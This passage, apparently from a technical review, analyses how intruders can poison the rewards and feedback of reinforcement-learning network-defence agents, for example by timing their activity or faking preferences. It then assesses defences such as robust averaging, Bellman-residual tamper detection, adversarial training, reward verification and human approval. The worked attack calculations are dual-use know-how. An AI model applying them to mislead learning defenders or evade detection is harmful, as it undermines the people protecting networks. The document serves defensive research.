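where V(clean) is the value of the best action after a "clean" report. Waiting now ranks first, however soon the intruder resumes. An agent that sees only the latest report cannot connect the later damage with its earlier decision. It blames the damage on having waited when the machine looked clean.

The intruder has to be patient, though, and resume activity after no more than about one in ten "clean" reports. Above that rate, the average penalty for waiting on a clean-looking machine would exceed 1, and the agent would start to isolate machines that looked clean.

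An agent that learns from whole episodes is harder to fool, because it can connect the intruder's return with the decision to wait. If the intruder resumes after k quiet steps and the agent isolates the machine one step later, the penalty for the original decision to wait is 10.9 × 0.9ᵏ. This falls below the penalty for isolating when k reaches 23. With 30-second steps, a pause of about 12 minutes would make waiting look better than isolating.

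The intruder could also make the right response look useless by becoming more active afterwards. When the response is to isolate a compromised machine, the intruder needs a second one, because successful isolation cuts off access to the first. Apart from the early experiment with deceptive behaviour on a ten-machine network, the evidence for such tactics comes from more abstract models.

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls one agent and wants to determine what another agent learns. The attacker cannot alter the learner's rewards or observations and can only change how its own agent behaves. In one of the paper's examples, restated here as network defence, an intruder attacks machine A or machine B, and the defender protects A, protects B or does nothing. The defender earns 1 for protecting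 the right machine, 0 for protecting the wrong one, and a fixed reward r between 0 and 1 for doing nothing.

Suppose the intruder normally attacks A, so the defender learns to protect A. To teach the defender to do nothing, the intruder has to become unpredictable. If it attacks A with probability p, protecting A earns p on average and protecting B earns 1 − p. One of these is always at least 0.5, so doing nothing can rank first only if its reward, r, is above 0.5. With r = 0.6, the intruder succeeds by attacking A between 40% and 60% of the time. With r = 0.4, no choice of targets will work, but an attacker who could change the rewards would raise r above 1.

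Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. This gives a defender only limited protection, because an intruder needs just one attack that works, not a method that works in every case.

An attacker can also change the training environment instead of an opponent's behaviour. In *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu (2023) steered learners towards chosen policies by altering settings such as the height of the ground in a simulated landscape. Attacks planned on a stand-in learner also worked on learners that used different algorithms. Xu did not test the attacks on a network defender.

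### Hiding what the attacker wants

Some defenders try to learn what an attacker values so that they can protect the right targets. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender commits to a random schedule for guarding several targets. The attacker observes how often the defender guards each target, but not where the guard will be on a given day, and then chooses a target to attack. A defender who does not know the attacker's preferences can try different schedules and record which target the attacker chooses under each.

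Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. Their example has one guard and two targets. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. The defender loses 1 in either case, and both sides get 0 if the attack fails.

If the guard is at A with probability c and at B otherwise, attacking A earns 3(1 − c) on average and attacking B earns c. The defender does best by making these equal, which gives c = 3/4. The attacker then earns 3/4 and the defender loses 1/4. (When both targets are equally attractive, the model assumes that the attacker picks the one the defender prefers, which here is A.)

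Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. When the defender tries guarding A 60% of the time, an honest attacker would attack A and gain 1.2 on average. The deceptive attacker attacks B instead and earns 0.6. From choices like this, the defender concludes that the two targets are equally valuable to the attacker and settles on c = 1/2. The attacker then attacks A and earns 3/2, twice as much as before, while the defender's loss doubles to 1/2.

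Gan and colleagues proved that this holds generally in such games. The attacker can always do best by leading the defender to its *maximin* strategy, the schedule with the best guaranteed result against any attacker. The defender can compute that schedule without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing by learning. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) notes that the result does not hold for Stackelberg games in general. However, *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the deceiver can still always compute false preferences that are at least close to the best ones.

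The defender can make this deception less profitable by deviating slightly from the schedule it has learned. If it guards A 50% of the time but B only 49%, an attacker who pretends to value them equally has to attack B to keep up the pretence. The attacker then earns about 1/2, less than the 3/4 it would earn by behaving honestly.

The defender in this model asks direct questions about the attacker's choices instead of learning by trial and reward, so the theorem does not describe a Q-learning agent. Gan and colleagues also leave out what the attacker loses by deceiving the defender while the defender is still learning, because they assume that the two sides then play for many more rounds. In the example, the attacker loses 0.6 once by falsely choosing B, and the deception later gains 0.75 in every round. An intruder who needs only one successful attack would have few later rounds to recover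 that loss.

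## Defences and what they cost

Few defences have been tested with false feedback on agents that protect a network. The Melbourne group tested several, including the inversion defence and the 5% reward increase, and the thesis on CSLE tested a corrective agent. In 2021 Huang and colleagues found very little work on defending against reward poisoning. More exists now, but most of it consists of proofs, small simulations of other tasks, or network simulations in which the rewards were accurate.

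| Defence | What it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | A policy computed from poisoned rewards | Proofs and simulated tasks with 4 to 18 states |
| Robust averaging | The learning update | Proofs and a simulated grid with 100 states |
| Checks against learned Q-values | Reports that arrive after training | Proofs and a simulation with 11 states |
| Training against a learning attacker | The policy, against new attacks on the network | Network simulations with accurate rewards |
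| Independent checks on the reward | The reward | A proof for one-step decisions |
| Frozen policies, release tests, fixed rules, human approval | The route from live feedback to action | Recommendations, with no test against false feedback |

### Planning for the worst true reward

An agent that suspects poisoning can work backwards from the rewards it received to what the true rewards might have been. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible to make one particular policy beat every alternative by a chosen margin. The defender considers every set of true rewards that such an attacker would have turned into the observed ones, and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across those sets.

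In the file server example, the true rewards are 0.6 for isolating and 0.2 for waiting, and later events don't matter. The attacker wants the reward for waiting to exceed the reward for isolating by 0.1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, moves both rewards by 0.25, lowering isolating from 0.6 to 0.35 and raising waiting from 0.2 to 0.45.

The defender sees only 0.35 and 0.45. If it knows that the attacker's margin is 0.1, the true rewards must be 0.35 + x for isolating and 0.45 − x for waiting, where x is zero or more. An agent that isolates with probability q then really earns, on average,

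q (0.35 + x) + (1 − q)(0.45 − x) = 0.45 − 0.1q + (2q − 1) x

If q is below ½, a large enough x can make the agent's reward arbitrarily low. If q is ½ or more, the worst case is x = 0, where the reward is highest at q = ½. The agent should therefore isolate half the time. It then earns 0.4, compared with 0.2 for an agent that believes the poisoned rewards and 0.6 for one that knows the true rewards.

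Banihashem and colleagues proved that the defended policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards, so the defender can calculate a guaranteed minimum for the true score. In a simulated chain of four states, the best policy had a true score of 0.34, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03. The paper's caption swaps the true and poisoned scores of the attacker's policy, but only the order used here fits the rest of the paper. Despite this guarantee, in some problems the defended policy can do worse than the attacker's under certain true rewards.

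The defender also has to guess the attacker's margin, usually by setting an upper limit on it. If the limit is too low, the method treats the rewards as clean and adopts the policy the attacker wanted. In the file server example, an attacker who knows that the limit is 0.2 can choose a margin of 0.3, which only increases each change to the rewards from 0.25 to 0.35. If the limit is too high and nobody has attacked, the defender may lose reward unnecessarily. With true rewards of 0.35 and 0.45, isolating half the time loses 0.05 per decision.

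I doubt this method would help much against a network intruder. It needs a complete table of rewards, known probabilities of moving between states, and an attacker who makes the smallest possible changes. An intruder who hides a running program changes the reward from −10 to 0 and has no way to fine-tune the difference. Even random errors added to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence in the simulations, because they hid the exact margins it depends on.

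### Learning from partly false rewards

Other methods limit how far any false reward can move an estimate, without guessing what the attacker wants. Ordinary Q-learning has no such limit. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) proves that an attacker who falsifies a small share of the rewards can cause an error of any size.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) limits the effect of false rewards with a *trimmed mean*, an average taken after cutting off the extremes. If an agent has isolated a machine ten times and received nine true rewards of −1 and one false reward of −100, the ordinary average is −10.9, while the trimmed mean is −1. The paper's method stores all the rewards for each pair of state and action, uses half of them to set the cutoffs and the other half to compute the average, and discards any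 result outside a plausible range.

With a share ε of the rewards false, the remaining error in the Q-values grows with

σ√ε / (1 − γ)

where σ measures the ordinary noise in the rewards. Four times as many false rewards therefore double the error. Maity and Mitra proved that no method can avoid an error of this order when the true rewards are noisy, because some false rewards look just like unusual true ones. If the true rewards have no noise, the median recovers them exactly as long as fewer than half are false.

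Their 2025 bound also grows as the least-tried action becomes rarer. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) removes this dependence and extends the method to false reports of the next state. The learner collects feedback in long batches and updates its whole table once per batch, using a robust average for every state and action. When both rewards and states are corrupted, the error is set by the larger of the reward term above and a term proportional to the share of false state reports.

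This defence is slow because each batch has to be long enough for the agent to try every action in every state many times. In the earlier example, the agent tried isolating the file server only about once in 45,000 steps. The theorem requires more than 20 times that number of steps per batch, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. At 30 seconds a step, a batch would take over ten months even without the logarithmic factor. A simulator could supply the steps much faster than a live network.

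The method also assumes that the attacker chooses what to inject but not when, because the steps open to corruption are picked at random, regardless of the state or action. An intruder who targets one response breaks this assumption. The 31 flips that reversed the file server ranking were 0.31% of all the stored rewards but 21% of the rewards for isolating. A defender who prepared for 0.31% corruption would trim far too little, and 21% is above the roughly 8% that the theorem can handle.

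In the 2026 simulation, ordinary Q-learning was far off even with 0.1% of rewards and states corrupted, while the batch method stayed close to the correct values. However, the false rewards were −1,000,000, while the true average rewards were between 0 and 10. A false reward of 0 that hides a true reward of −10 would be much harder to trim.

A second line of theory measures *regret*, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best policy over T episodes. C is the total corruption, which some papers count in episodes and others by the size of the changes. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first regret bound under corruption for tasks with several steps, covering false rewards and altered transitions. Its worst-case bound grows as C√T + C². For 10,000 episodes with 100 corrupted, that is 20,000, twice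 the number of episodes, so the bound is of little use. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaced the product of C and √T with a sum.

Two papers from 2026 give tighter results in narrower settings. *Taming the Monster Every Context* covers one-step decisions and gives regret that grows roughly as √(TC), but it assumes that the attacker chooses the corrupted rounds in advance. In *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, the extra loss grows with √C. That result assumes that the learner has full information about the rewards, including those for actions it did not take. A response agent does not have this information.

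*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) addresses a stronger attacker, who sees each action before falsifying its reward. Many learners divide each reward by the probability of the chosen action, to correct for actions they rarely choose. If an agent isolates once in 1,360 decisions, a false reward of 1 for isolating then counts as 1,360. Di and Gu's algorithm keeps the extra loss to about dC, where d is the number of features that describe an action, and no algorithm can do much better. The algorithm needs the value of C in advance and applies only to one-step decisions.

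All these bounds are useful when C is small compared with T. If an intruder falsifies a fixed share of the rewards, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the permitted loss, except in the full-information setting.

### Detecting tampered feedback

If an agent has already learned accurate Q-values, it can use them to check later feedback. The *Bellman equation* states that a correct Q-value equals the average reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test for an attacker who sits between the agent and the system it controls. The attacker first watches to learn how the system behaves, then takes control of it and sends the agent invented reports. The test has three steps:

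1. After each action, a program computes the deviation d = Q(s, a) − r − γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). This is the gap in the Q-learning rule with its sign reversed.
2. It averages the deviations separately for each pair of state and action, and leaves out pairs with too few visits.
3. It raises an alarm if the largest average, ignoring the sign, exceeds (1 + γ)e, where e is an upper limit on the error in the learned Q-values.

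In the office workstation example, isolating a compromised machine has a Q-value of −1, and a clean machine has a value of 0. After a true report, the deviation is −1 − (−1) − 0.9 × 0 = 0. If an attacker makes the cleaned machine still look infected, the best next value is −1 and the deviation rises to 0.9. With Q-values accurate to within 0.1, the alarm threshold is 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a long run of such reports would trigger the alarm.

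An attacker can dilute the average by falsifying only some of the reports. Rani and Franceschetti proved that the test still detects the attack, with few false alarms, if

ν Φ > 2 (1 + γ) e

where ν is the share of time spent attacking and Φ is the smallest shift in the average deviation for any pair of state and action. If the only shift that matters is the 0.9 in the example, the attacker must be active more than 42% of the time for the guarantee to hold. Below that, detection depends on how the errors in the Q-values happen to fall. The condition is also demanding because a single pair that the attacker imitates perfectly makes Φ zero, although a large deviation in any other pair can still trigger the alarm.

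They also proved that, for any detection method to work, the agent's learning time must grow at least in proportion to the time the attacker has spent watching the system. Their own test achieves this proportional growth, with a multiplier of (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. The multiplier is about 9 at the discount factor of 0.4 used in their simulation, but 3,610 at 0.9. A response agent that plans far ahead has a high discount factor, so it would need much more clean experience.

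The simulation used 11 positions on a line and three actions. Over 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was close to a straight line, as the proof predicts.

The test does not protect the original training. Q-learning fits its values to consistently false feedback, so the agent would later treat the same feedback as normal. An intruder who hides a compromise from the start can also escape detection, because the agent sees "clean", waits, receives a reward of 0 and sees "clean" again, which produces a deviation of zero. Legitimate changes to a network could trigger false alarms, for instance when a software update changes how often machines fail. Rani and Franceschetti leave such changes to future work.

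### Training against an attacker that learns

A defender can also prepare for attackers who adapt by practising against one. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, applied this to alert prioritisation, where analysts have time to inspect only some of the alerts. Their attacker knows the defender's policy and sees every waiting alert, but does not know which ones the analysts will inspect next. The two sides train in rounds:

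1. Each side starts with a few policies, and a program computes the best random mixture of them for each.
2. The attacker learns, by actor-critic reinforcement learning, the best reply to the defender's mixture. The defender does the same against the attacker's mixture.
3. Each side adds its new policy to its collection, and the program recomputes the mixtures.
4. Training stops when neither side gains much from another policy, which took fewer than 15 rounds.

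The randomness matters because an attacker can evade a fixed order of priorities by choosing attacks whose alerts always rank at the bottom. Tong and colleagues tested the method with the detection program Suricata on the CICIDS2017 traffic. Measured by the defender's expected loss, it did 50% better than spreading inspections evenly over the types of alert, and Suricata's built-in priorities did worse than both. It still did better than both when the defender misjudged how many attacks the attacker could mount. In a second test, on credit card fraud, an older method did 7% better than theirs against a simple greedy attacker.

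More recently, in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos added two attacker actions to CAGE 2. One floods a machine's services with traffic. The other is a stealthy break-in that the defender detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary kind. They used a *behaviour tree*, a diagram that divides a task into ordered stages and checks, to reward the attacker for progress through each stage of an attack. The tree does not restrict the defender.

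They first trained attackers against an existing defender called KEEP, then retrained KEEP against those attackers and the two original scripted ones. The table shows the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server and the defender's average score over 1,000 episodes.

| New attacker actions | Disruption before retraining | Disruption after | Score before | Score after |
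|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 43% | 0% | −392.4 | −21.3 |
| Stealthy break-in | 71% | 8% | −757.5 | −55.2 |
| Both | 63% | 0% | −894.1 | −39.7 |

Retraining made KEEP slightly worse against the original attackers, with scores falling from −14.9 and −16.8 to between −18.8 and −24.9. A larger uncertainty is whether a new attacker could find another way in, because the researchers tested the retrained defender against the attackers it had just practised against and did not train a new one. Designing the tree also takes expert knowledge, and Wu and colleagues note that adversarial training tends to need a lot of computing power.

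None of these attackers tampers with the feedback. In both studies the simulator computes the defender's reward from an accurate record of which attacks succeeded. Tong and colleagues also assume that inspecting any one alert from an attack always exposes it, so their analysts never make a mistake. Training prepares the policy for clever attacks on the network but gives it no practice with false rewards. If the policy kept learning after deployment, false rewards could undo what it had learned in the simulator.

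This method is itself vulnerable to false data. The defender estimates the normal number of false alarms from old logs, assuming those logs contain too few real attacks to matter. If an intruder had been setting off one type of alert for months, the defender would mistake those alerts for routine false alarms.

### Limiting what live feedback can change

The remaining measures restrict the learner instead of repairing its feedback. The simplest is to freeze the policy. An organisation that updates the policy from time to time can test each new version on trusted scenarios before release.

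Average reward is a weak release test. Suppose an attack has made the agent wait in a state where it should isolate the file server. Each such mistake lowers the reward by 0.4, and 3% of steps fall in that state, so the average reward drops by 0.012 per step. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the tester needs about 28,000 independent steps before that drop is twice the statistical error. Putting the agent in that exact state and checking its response would reveal the fault at once, but the tester has to think of the state first. A backdoor would pass both tests unless the tester included its trigger.

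Capping rewards reduces the harm from each false one, but a cap alone cannot make an agent provably safe under Zhang and colleagues' rule. With rewards limited to a range of width w, two Q-values can differ by at most w / (1 − γ), so the rule guarantees safety only against changes smaller than w/2. An attacker can always change a reward by at least w/2 by moving it to the farther end of the range. A tight cap also gives disasters the same penalty as minor problems.

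Defences that check the reward against independent evidence have stronger support. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies one-step decisions with an attacker who sees every action and reward. This attacker can ruin any efficient learner with an amount of false reward that grows only as log T, where T is the number of decisions. But a learner that can verify some rewards recovers fully, and the number of checks it needs grows at the same rate. Going from 10,000 decisions to a million raises the number of checks by half.

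On a network, a check might mean that a technician inspects the machine, or that a sensor the intruder does not control reports on the same event. For an agent that receives 2,880 rewards a day, checking a random 1% of them takes 29 inspections daily and gives a 27% chance of catching at least one of the 31 false rewards in the file server attack. Checking 10% raises the chance to 96% but takes 288 inspections. Checking only the rewards that are about to change the agent's top-ranked response would take fewer inspections, though I know of no test of this on a network defender.

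Fixed rules keep some decisions out of the learner's control. Tong and colleagues made their defender always inspect types of alert that harmless traffic never sets off. They added this rule to speed up training, but it also meant that no false reward could teach the agent to ignore those alerts. However, fixed rules make the defender predictable. An intruder who can trigger such an alert at will can use up the analysts' time, and if a rule always isolates a machine after a certain alert, the intruder can choose which machines go offline. Potteiger and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which behaviour trees switch a defender between several learned policies. Such a tree could also hold fixed rules that override the learned policies, but those studies examined attackers who change tactics, not false feedback.

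Human approval makes sense when a mistaken response would do more harm than the delay. Suppose approval takes ten minutes, or 20 steps, and each step with an active intruder carries a penalty of 10. Waiting for approval then adds a penalty of 200 if the alert is real. If isolating a clean workstation carries a penalty of 1, automatic isolation is better unless the chance of a real intrusion is below about 0.5%. If isolating a clean production server carries a penalty of 500, approval is better whenever that chance is below about 71%. These thresholds assume that the person always decides correctly. Approval also protects only the action, not what the agent learns afterwards.

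### Less exposure, slower adaptation

Lowering the learning rate makes an agent harder to mislead but slower to adapt to real changes. With a rate of 0.1, four false rewards of −0.6 were enough to make the agent rank isolating the server below waiting. With a rate of 0.01, the attacker needs 41. But if the network really changes, so that isolating the server now earns −0.6, the slower agent also needs 41 true rewards to make the same adjustment. An agent with no other evidence cannot tell an attack from a real change, because the rewards are identical in both cases.

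Freezing the policy is the extreme case, since it blocks true feedback about new kinds of attack along with false feedback. KEEP did well against the attackers it was trained for but allowed disruption in 63% of steps once the attacker had both new actions. Retraining in the simulator solved that problem without exposing the agent to live rewards, but someone had to know what the new actions were and add them to the simulator. A company that learns about a new attack from its own incident has to do that work while the old policy is still in use.
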